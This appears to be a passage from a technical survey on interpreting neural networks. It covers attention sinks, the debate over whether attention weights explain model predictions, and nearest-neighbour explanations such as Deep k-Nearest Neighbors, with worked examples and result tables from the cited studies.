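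The term $b\cdot k_j$ is the same for every position $i$, so a key aligned with $b$ receives more attention weight from every position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into a vector with a few extremely large entries, and the key matrices in later layers convert those entries into a key aligned with $b$.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by altering the model as it processed 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of each sample placed on the first position.

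| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Delete the first token's own vector and keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Set every query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that use the extreme entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Deleting the token's content barely changed the sink, but changing its position vector almost eliminated it. So in GPT-2, a bright first column is not evidence that the model relied on the first word. Many other architectures develop sinks even though they lack the query bias or another part of GPT-2's mechanism. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

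A sink can also be useful. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that switch a head off from sinks that broadcast, sending the same substantial vector to many positions. The two look identical in a heatmap, but they differ in the length of the sink's value vector and in whether the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. In a large image transformer, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while a second group in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and broadcast a shared vector.

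Fesser and colleagues tested this by intervening on the sinks. Setting the value vector of a switching-off sink to zero made little difference to the model's final representations, but giving it an ordinary value or blocking attention to it disrupted them. For broadcasting sinks, removing the sink's contribution had a clear effect. So some positions that attract a lot of weight are informative, although sinks are usually described as uninformative tokens and Su and colleagues include this in their definition. These experiments used image models in which every patch can draw on every other. In a text generator, the first position never receives information from later tokens, so a sink there can't collect and redistribute the content of the prompt.

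Many analysts delete the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights to make the words easier to compare. In the example with the start marker, this turns 6, 3 and 1 per cent back into 60, 30 and 10. The heatmap then looks identical to the original head's, even though the head's output is a tenth of the size. Leaving the column in, or printing the sink's weight and the length of its value vector next to the map, keeps that difference visible.

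## Testing whether attention weights account for the prediction

Researchers had been publishing attention heatmaps for about five years before they began to test systematically whether the highlighted words were responsible for the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran what was, as far as they knew, the first formal test. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, though the two papers agree on more than their titles suggest.

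Both used small recurrent text classifiers of the kind described in the previous section, with one attention layer and a linear output layer. The recurrent part, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text forwards and backwards, so its state at each word can hold information from the whole text.

### Comparing attention with gradients and word removal

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, then by gradient, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs. They also compared attention with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output. For contrast, they trained a simpler classifier with an "averaging" encoder that processes every word separately.

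| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
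| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

The figures are mean correlations, and where a range is given, it covers the two classes. Nearly all the correlations on the hospital records were statistically significant, but Jain and Wallace point out that this is mostly because the records are long.

They held the attention weights fixed when they took the gradients, and this affects what the correlations mean. Let $v_s$ be the logit that the state at position $s$ would produce if it had all the attention. The logit is then $\sum_s \alpha_s v_s$, and a change in the word vector $x_t$ affects it in two ways:

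$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s \frac{\partial v_s}{\partial x_t} + \sum_s v_s \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_t}$$

The first sum is the effect through the states, and the second is the effect through the weights. Jain and Wallace kept only the first, reasoning that a heatmap shows one particular set of weights, so the gradient should show how the output responds with those weights held fixed.

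The three-word example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. The weights for "film", "great" and "slow" were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With attention fixed, and with values proportional to the word vectors, gradient times input has magnitudes of 0.06, 0.6 and 0.1, and its τ with the weights is −0.33. Deleting each word and letting the softmax redistribute its weight changes the logit by 0.69, 0.62 and 0.17. That is the same order as the weights, so τ is 1. (Measured as changes in probability, which is what Jain and Wallace used, "great" narrowly overtakes "film" and τ is 0.33.)

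Fixing the weights also favours the averaging encoder. In that encoder, $v_s$ depends only on the word at position $s$, so the first sum reduces to $\alpha_t\,\partial v_t/\partial x_t$. The attention weight is therefore a factor in the gradient it is compared with, which accounts for some of the 0.69 agreement on SST. But the averaging encoder also agreed much better with leave-one-out scores, by about 0.375 on average, and those scores allow the attention weights to change, so the difference between the encoders is not just a result of fixing the weights.

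A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but reply that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, that correlation was more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace leave open whether attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing.

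### Different weights with the same prediction

The second set of experiments, which caused most of the dispute, changed the attention weights of trained models. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, without changing the states, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

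Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69. Many of the weights they found were close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the model had attended mainly to "waste". Alternative weights concentrated on "was" gave the same output, 0.01.

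The three-word head also has alternatives that differ sharply from the original weights. Weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48 give

$$0 \times 0.1 + 0.52 \times 2 + 0.48 \times (-1) = 0.56$$

which is the original output, although "film" has gone from the largest weight to none. The divergence is 0.29. The average IMDB review in these experiments had 179 words, which leaves far more freedom than three. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore consider it unsurprising that the search succeeded.

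Other attention weights can give the same output, so the model didn't need these particular weights to reach it. That doesn't show that the model reached it some other way, just as being able to pay a 56 pence bill with different coins doesn't change which coins someone used. But a reader who sees "film" brightly shaded will probably assume that the output depended on the word's high attention weight, and the alternative weights show that it didn't.

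Wiegreffe and Pinter object that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may provide an explanation without providing the only one. They also object that the search chose new weights freely for every text. A real model computes its weights from the states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer may be unlikely to compute their weights, but maintain that if several explanations are plausible, a model should highlight all of them.

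The Diabetes data were an exception. A few words are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes when they appear in a patient's record. For patients the model classified as diabetic, moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed learned attention. They trained versions that gave every position the same weight and compared their F1 scores with those of the originals. The F1 score combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

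| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention added less than one point on SST and the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets as unsuitable for the question and kept SST as a borderline case. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, on 20 Newsgroups, therefore came from a task where attention hardly matters.

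Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights, to see how much attention varies from that alone. On SST it varied surprisingly little. On the negative Diabetes records it varied widely from one model to the next, so finding very different attention weights for those records is weaker evidence than it seemed.

They also trained complete models to attend differently. The new model $a$ had to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away from $b$'s:

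$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. On each of the four remaining datasets, training produced a model with a divergence between 0.41 and 0.51 and an F1 score within one point of the original. Increasing the divergence further lowered F1 on Diabetes, to about 0.64 at the maximum divergence, but barely lowered it on SST. The search over individual texts had produced much larger divergences for the same change in predictions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the search considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated.

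The remaining test used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately, without context. The last row below gives the F1 scores of the alternative LSTMs themselves, for comparison.

| Weights used by the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
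| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the alternative LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *Alternative LSTM making its own predictions* | *0.690* | *0.938* | *0.815* | *0.905* |

The simple network predicted better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that is useful beyond the model that produced them. This is good evidence that the weights are informative about the task, but weaker evidence about what the LSTM relied on, because the LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text. For example, a low weight on "good" after "not" would give the simple network useful information about context, which it otherwise lacks.

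Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor results of the alternative weights on three datasets as a sign that these models have lost something the original had learned. But the last two rows also support Jain and Wallace. On SST, the alternative LSTM scored 0.815 even though its attention weights were a worse guide to the useful words than equal weights were. The LSTM's state at almost any position can contain evidence from elsewhere in the sentence, so a large weight in such a model is only weak evidence that the word at that position mattered.

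### Why changed weights often make no difference

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain the tolerance with $v_t$, the logit that each position would produce alone. The model's logit is the attention-weighted average of these values, so if the three positions in the example had logits of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55, any attention weights would give a logit between 0.5 and 0.6.

In LSTMs trained on AG News, a single position gave the correct class a probability of 0.89 on average. Most words in a news story are neutral, so most positions would have given a probability near 0.5 if each had reflected only its own word. The encoder had spread the evidence over nearly the whole text, so it made little difference where the attention went.

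Tutek and Šnajder therefore added a penalty in training that keeps each state close to its own word vector. This lowered the average to 0.62 and made the models depend more on their attention weights. Shuffling the weights now reduced F1 by 18.0 points on SST instead of 5.0, and by 43.3 on IMDB instead of 13.4. Without shuffling, the penalty lowered the score by about one point. In preliminary results, deeper LSTMs depended less on their weights. On AG News, shuffling lowered the score by 3.9 points with one layer and 0.1 with three.

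Replacing the attention weights of a finished IMDB model with equal ones lowered its score by 10.0 points, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found a drop of only 2.3 points when they trained a model with equal weights from the start. The finished model therefore relied on its attention weights, even though a model can learn the task nearly as well without them.

Attention weights can explain a prediction only if the model depends on them, but that dependence alone doesn't make the explanation faithful. Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not sufficient. The penalty also produces a different model, so it can't help explain an existing one.

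*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), a later study, partly supports using attention as an explanation. It grouped the states by attention rank (all the top-ranked states in a dataset, then all the second-ranked ones, and so on) and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the attention formula from the first translation networks, higher-ranked states consistently tended to carry more information, though the order became unreliable when the weights were close together. Because the method pools states across a dataset, the results support attention as a rough guide on average but don't validate the heatmap of any single prediction. The method also measures the information in each state, some of which may come from words other than the one at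 that position.

### Setting the largest weight to zero

Even if the weights could have been different, the largest one might still mark the position that mattered most. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by setting a weight to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1, and rerunning only the final classification layer. They describe this test as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, because it leaves out everything the encoder did beforehand.

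Most of their results on removing a single weight come from classifiers that attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. They removed weights only from the second step. Removing the highest sentence weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one did, and in most of the exceptions the two changes were nearly equal. But the difference was often tiny, even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4.

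Serrano and Smith also counted how often a removal changed the predicted class. In 8.7 per cent of cases on Yahoo Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the prediction but removing a random one didn't. The reverse happened in 1.3 per cent. In 89.6 per cent neither removal changed the prediction, although the average question had only about six sentences. They suggest this is partly because a question often has several sentences that each make the topic clear.

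Because of this kind of redundancy, the test has to remove several positions. Serrano and Smith removed them in order of attention weight until the prediction changed, then repeated the process in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. In the three-word example, the prediction is positive because the logit is above zero. The attention order starts with "film", whose removal raises the logit to 1.25, and the prediction changes only once "great" is removed too. The gradient with respect to a weight is the word's value, so the gradient order starts with "great", whose removal lowers the logit to −0.06 and changes the prediction.

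For every trained model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The attention order usually beat a random one. In recurrent models that attended directly to hundreds of words, all the orders often required removing a large fraction of the words, so even the better orders didn't give a short list of reasons.

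The encoder also affected how many removals it took to change a prediction. It took far fewer when the encoder could combine only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ordering the removals by attention weight worked about as well as ordering them by gradient, or better.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, used a stricter version of the test that deletes the top-ranked word from the input itself. They averaged results over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. With the attention formula that Wen and colleagues favour, deleting the word ranked highest by weight changed 8.4 per cent of predictions, and deleting the word ranked highest by weight times gradient changed 11.7 per cent. They also trained models in which each word has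 an additional score that doesn't depend on context. With the simplest version of this score, the result for weight times gradient rose to 14.0 per cent but the result for weight alone fell to 7.3 per cent, so the improvement depended on using the gradient.

### Why not use an input attribution instead?

Bastings and Filippova see no reason to prefer attention to methods designed to find the input words that mattered most, if that is the aim. They think researchers in the dispute have overlooked this simpler issue. They also find it ironic that researchers assess attention by comparing it with gradients, since the comparison treats gradients as the better measure. Convenience is also a weak reason to use attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

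This is persuasive as advice about which method to try first, but it needs care as a reading of the correlation results, because gradients are an imperfect standard. For instance, the gradient for an important word can be close to zero when the output saturates. Leave-one-out misses redundant words and can produce text unlike anything in training. Jain and Wallace say they don't treat either measure as ground truth. When two measures correlate poorly, we can't tell from that alone which one is wrong. The removal experiments are stronger evidence against attention because they compare rankings by their effect on the model, though they share the weaknesses of leave-one-out. More recent removal tests compare gradients and attention directly, and their results depend on how the analyst removes the words.

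Bastings and Filippova also question whether text classification was the right task. They cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal weights substantially hurt a translation model's performance, while random weights barely affected text classifiers. Attention could be more informative in tasks where models need it to perform well.

### Attention in larger language models

The models in the 2019 experiments were tiny by current standards, with one attention layer and usually two possible outputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from modern language models, although it was written to find out whether researchers can study an open model to learn about a closed one, whose developer doesn't release its weights.

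They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each prompt, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They could read attention from only five open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The table shows $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's scores that another model's scores account for.

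| Comparison among the five open models | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Attention in one model and in another, averaged | 0.904 |
| Attention in one model and in another, maximum | 0.859 |
| Attention in one model and in another, rollout | 0.861 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence in one model and in another | 0.399 |
| Averaged attention in one model and deletion effects in another | 0.005 |

The models distributed their attention in nearly the same way, but deleting a sentence often affected them differently. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers agreed poorly with the other models' answers, attended to the same places. Measurement noise doesn't explain the lower agreement on deletion effects, because repeating the deletion measurements gave an agreement of at least 0.913. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median agreement on deletion effects across all eleven models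 from 0.451 to 0.168, while averaged attention still agreed at 0.801.

Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that an attention map is right. The models could all attend to the same uninformative places, for instance because they share attention sinks. The map also depends on how attention is summarized. Within a single model, rollout was almost unrelated to averaged or maximum attention ($r^2$ of at most 0.054), although each of the three agreed well across models. An analyst could therefore produce two heatmaps for one prediction that have almost nothing in common, and both would look highly reproducible.

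The 0.005 needs more caution, because it is the $r^2$ between one model's attention and the effects of deletions in another. But if the two models' attention scores have an $r^2$ of 0.904 with each other, the second model's own attention can't have an $r^2$ above about 0.14 with those effects, which is still low.

A more serious problem is that the deletion effect, as Chlenski and colleagues define it, is positive or negative depending on whether the sentence favoured "yes" or "no", while attention weights are never negative. Suppose a sentence with a weight of 0.5 shifts the log-odds by 2 in one prompt and by −2 in another. The decisive sentence has a high weight both times, but the correlation over many such pairs would be zero. The result shows that attention weights don't predict which way a sentence pushes the answer, but they may still identify influential sentences regardless of direction.

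### Routing and importance

Attention weights record how much of each position's value vector went into a particular sum, and none of these experiments casts doubt on that. The experiments test whether a large share in the sum makes a word important to the prediction.

An experiment on a single weight can't cleanly isolate that importance, because changing the weight at one position usually changes the weights at others. When "film" loses its weight in the three-word head, the larger weights on the other words add 0.75 to the logit, while losing the contribution from "film" subtracts only 0.06. Bastings and Filippova report a philosophical version of this problem from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while keeping everything else in the network the same. That requirement seems too strict, since later steps should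 change if attention has any effect.

How attention routes information is worth studying for its own sake. Bastings and Filippova criticize attention as a measure of word importance, but their criticism doesn't apply to the studies they cite that identified distinct functions for different attention heads in transformers. Researchers doing that work want to know what a head did, so it doesn't matter that different weights could have produced the same output.

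A small attention weight does not prove that a model ignored a word. Bastings and Filippova describe a training method by Pruthi and colleagues that reduces the attention on chosen words. The resulting models gave those words little weight but demonstrably still relied on them.

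## Retrieving the nearest training examples

To find the nearest training examples, the analyst first runs every training example through the trained network once and stores its label and its representation at a chosen layer. The analyst then runs the new input through the same network and retrieves the $k$ examples whose stored representations are closest to the input's. This takes no backward pass, but the analyst has to rebuild the store after retraining the network, because retraining changes the representations.

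*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) points out that nearest neighbor methods assume little about the data but still need a feature space and a distance, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. A poor choice is harder to notice when the neighbors serve as an explanation, because the search returns $k$ examples whatever the feature space and distance, and there is no accuracy figure to check.

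### Which representation to store

A text network produces one vector per position, so the analyst must first reduce each text to a single fixed-size vector. Common choices are the classification token's vector, the final state of a recurrent network, and the average or maximum over all positions. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) tried several of these with BERT and the closely related RoBERTa in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, and found that the classification token's vector from the last layer worked best.

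The choice of layer affects what kind of similarity the search finds. Early layers of an image network respond to simple shapes and colours, so neighbours found there tend to look alike. Later layers separate the classes. Papernot and McDaniel found that the 75 nearest training images for pictures of traffic signs had fewer different labels in later layers than in early ones. Neighbours from the last layer will therefore usually agree with the prediction, which makes their agreement weak evidence that the training data support it.

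Even within one layer, the choice of vector matters. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a store of 103 million Wikipedia contexts to help a language model predict the next word, and tried six vectors from the model's last layer. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 17.96 without the store. It fell to 16.06 with the best vector, the normalised input to the feed-forward network, but only to 17.06 with the same vector before normalisation. These figures measure how much each vector helps prediction, so they don't show which one best explains a model that never consults a store.

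Analysts of language models can also rank training examples with a separate embedding model, with gradients or by word overlap. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found that these families of methods agree little with one another, and that how much they agree depends on the task.

### How the distance changes the answer

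Suppose a network represents a new film review as (1, 2), and the store holds three training reviews. The last layer subtracts 1.5 times the first number from the second and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. It classifies all three training reviews correctly. The new review scores 0.5, so the network predicts "positive".

| Training review | Label | Euclidean distance | Euclidean distance after rescaling | Cosine similarity |
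|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | negative | 0.71 | 2.02 | 0.949 |
| (1, 1) | negative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.949 |
| (2, 4) | positive | 2.24 | 4.12 | 1.000 |

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and it selects (1.5, 1.5), a negative review. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The nearest example under cosine similarity is (2, 4), a positive review, because that vector points in the same direction as (1, 2), although it is twice as long. For the same model and prediction, the conformity with $k=1$ is 0 under Euclidean distance and 1 under cosine similarity.

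The fourth column shows the effect of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the training data, here 0.25 for the first and 2 for the second. This stops coordinates with a large spread from dominating the distance and makes (1, 1) the nearest review. Rajani and colleagues subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation before they measure Euclidean distances. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect Euclidean distances, but it can change cosine similarities a lot because it moves the point from which directions are measured. If the mean were (2, 2), the similarity of (2, 4) would fall from 1 to 0.

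Neither cosine similarity nor Euclidean distance is the correct choice in general. Cosine similarity suits this example because the last layer has no constant term, so doubling a vector doubles the score and leaves the predicted class unchanged. However, it treats the original and doubled vectors as identical, even though the doubled one gets a more confident prediction. If the analyst first scales all vectors to length 1, the two measures give the same ranking, because the squared Euclidean distance is then $2-2\cos(a,b)$.

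### How many neighbours, and from which classes

A small $k$ makes the list depend heavily on a few examples, and a large $k$ brings in less similar ones. A large $k$ can also penalise rare classes. If a class has only 20 training examples and $k$ is 75, the conformity of a prediction for that class can't exceed 20/75, or about 0.27.

Researchers usually tune $k$ for prediction, and the best value may be far more examples than anyone would read. Rajani and colleagues used 16 neighbours for a training set of 1,666 examples and 64 for one of about 163,000. Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved 1,024 neighbours for each word, and their results kept improving as $k$ grew.

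With two classes, an odd $k$ prevents a tied vote. But the set of closest points may not be unique, because several can be equally far away, as Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*. In the example, both negative reviews have a cosine similarity of 0.949, so which of them appears in a list of two depends on the tie-breaking rule.

The analyst must also decide whether to search all classes or only the predicted one. For the review above, a Euclidean search restricted to positive reviews would return (2, 4) and leave out two closer negative reviews. When the search covers only the predicted class, every example it returns supports the prediction, so conformity is always 1 and uninformative.

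Papernot and McDaniel restricted the search in this way to investigate a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used image network classified as "basketball". Other researchers had presented the error as a possible case of racial bias. The ten nearest basketball images showed seven black and three white players, usually with a similar-looking ball in the air. Cropping out the football changed the prediction to "racket", and the nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players on grass. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the ball contributed to the first prediction, but they don't rule out an effect of skin colour.

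The idea to test came from the neighbours, and the change after cropping is direct evidence that the removed part of the picture mattered. The seven-to-three split is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion among all the basketball images. We also can't tell from the list whether an image from another class was closer than any of the ten.

### Exact and approximate search

An exact search finds the true nearest neighbours and is fast enough for a few thousand examples. A store for a language model is much larger because it has one entry per token of text. Khandelwal and colleagues built a store of 103 million entries with 1,024 numbers each, which would take about 420 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The search software they used, FAISS, sorts the vectors into 4,096 clusters and searches only the 32 whose centres are closest to the query. It also compresses each vector to 64 bytes,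 which reduces the store to about 7 gigabytes.

An approximate search can miss a close neighbour in a cluster it doesn't examine, and compression makes the distances less accurate. When Khandelwal and colleagues calculated the distances to the retrieved entries with uncompressed vectors, perplexity improved from 16.5 to 16.06. An analyst can check an approximate index by running an exact search for a small sample of inputs and counting the neighbours the index missed.

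### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors classifier searches for the training examples nearest to the input at every layer of a trained network and bases its prediction on their labels. It finds candidates with locality-sensitive hashing, an approximate search method that tends to give vectors with high cosine similarity the same short code.

For each possible label $j$, the classifier counts the neighbours that carry a different label. This count is the nonconformity of the input $x$ with that label:

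$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\big|$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of labels of the $k$ nearest neighbours at layer $\lambda$. To judge whether a count is unusually high, the classifier compares it with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. If $A$ is the list of calibration counts, each computed for the example's true label, the p-value of label $j$ is

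$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

Suppose the network has two layers and $k$ is 3, so there are six neighbours. Five are labelled "negative" and one is labelled "positive". The ten calibration counts are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

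| Label | Dissenting neighbours | Calibration counts at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 1 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| positive | 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The prediction is "negative", with a credibility of 0.7 and a confidence of 1. A credibility of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the calibration examples had at least as many differently labelled neighbours as this input, not that the prediction has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

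Confidence can be high even when the training data support no label well. If the six neighbours were split evenly among three labels, then for each of those labels, four neighbours would have a different label and the p-value would be 0.1. Confidence would be 0.9 but credibility only 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs and mainly evaluated credibility.

They tested the classifier on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, and traffic signs, with 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration examples. Accuracy hardly changed when the neighbours' labels replaced the softmax. It went from 99.2 to 99.1 per cent on handwritten digits, from 90.6 to 90.9 on house numbers, and from 93.4 to 93.6 on traffic signs. They then gave the digit networks inputs unlike their training data:

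| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters from A to J | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Photographs of objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45 degrees | 18% | 33% |

The figure of below 10 per cent in Papernot and McDaniel's summary therefore holds only for the network trained on handwritten digits. The two columns of percentages are also on different scales. On ordinary test images, the softmax probability was almost always above 80 per cent, while credibility for house numbers was spread over the whole range. So a low credibility is less unusual than an equally low softmax probability, and comparing the averages doesn't show which measure better separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

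The calibration set helps in choosing a cut-off. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, at most about one in ten should have a credibility below 0.1.

A further weakness is that credibility depends on the neighbours' labels, not their distances. An input far from all the training data would get the highest possible credibility if its nearest neighbours all shared a label.

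Searching at every layer can also show where a prediction begins to go wrong. Papernot and McDaniel tested adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. In the lower layers, the neighbours of these images had a wider mix of labels than the neighbours of ordinary images, and some still belonged to the correct class. The nearest-neighbour classifier could therefore recover some of the right answers. On handwritten digits, it raised accuracy from the ordinary network's 0.7 per cent to 94.4 per cent against one attack, but only from 0.7 to 16.8 per cent against another.

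An attacker who knows about the search can instead alter an image so that its first-layer representation resembles that of an image from another class. This fooled the classifier on 19.6 per cent of handwritten digits and 70.0 per cent of house numbers. Many of the altered house numbers were also ambiguous to a person or looked like a different digit.

### Scoring words by their effect on conformity

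Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, get word scores from the search by deleting one word at a time. If $c(y\mid x)$ is the conformity of the predicted label $y$, the score of word $w_i$ is

$$g(w_i)=c(y\mid x)-c(y\mid x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. They call this conformity leave-one-out.

One model was a bidirectional LSTM with five layers to search, so retrieving 75 neighbours per layer gives 375 neighbours. Suppose that 300 of the neighbours of "we never feel anything for these characters" are labelled "negative", a conformity of 0.8. If deleting "never" reduces the number to 225, conformity falls to 0.6 and "never" scores 0.2. If deleting "these" leaves the number at 300, "these" scores 0.

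Wallace and colleagues used a k-d tree to find the neighbours, accepting a slower search to keep the explanations accurate. Other values of $k$ gave similar results. On five text classification tasks, predicting from neighbours instead of the softmax changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On SNLI, a sixth dataset, accuracy fell from 81.2 to 81.0 per cent.

They compared the method with gradient times input and with ordinary leave-one-out, which measures the fall in softmax probability. They counted a word as highlighted if it had more than about 5 per cent of the sentence's total importance. In film-review sentences that averaged 20.23 words, the method highlighted 3.65 words on average, against 5.32 for gradients and 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out. Fewer highlighted words make a map easier to read, but the count doesn't show whether the right words were highlighted.

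Another test used the word "terribly", which is negative by itself but can intensify praise, as in "terribly charismatic". Wallace and colleagues made 66 examples by taking positive reviews containing "great", replacing it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and putting "terribly" in front. They then used each method to rank the words in an example from most negative to most positive, so a rank of 1 means the method scored "terribly" as the strongest evidence against a positive review.

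| Method | Average rank of "terribly" |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.1 |
| Ordinary leave-one-out | 1.68 |
| Conformity leave-one-out | 7.9 |

Wallace and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is more precise, because it responds less to irrelevant changes. Its result is also closer to how a person reads the sentence. But ordinary leave-one-out measures how the softmax probability changes when "terribly" is removed. If the probability rises, the softmax classifier treated the word as negative, and a faithful explanation of that classifier should show this. Conformity leave-one-out explains a different classifier, which uses a vote among neighbours, although the two are about equally accurate.

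The third test used SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier researchers had found that some words in the hypothesis predict the label, such as "sleeping", which often appears in contradictions. Wallace and colleagues checked how each method ranked fifteen of these words by importance, with 1 being the most important word in the input.

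| Word | Label it gives away | Conformity leave-one-out | Ordinary leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "outside" | entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| "tall" | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| "nobody" | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "sleeping" | contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| "no" | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |

Conformity leave-one-out ranked fourteen of the fifteen words higher, and the methods tied on "nobody". This makes it useful for looking for shortcuts. However, the list of words came from statistics about the dataset, not from tests on this model, so the result doesn't prove that the model relied on every one of them.

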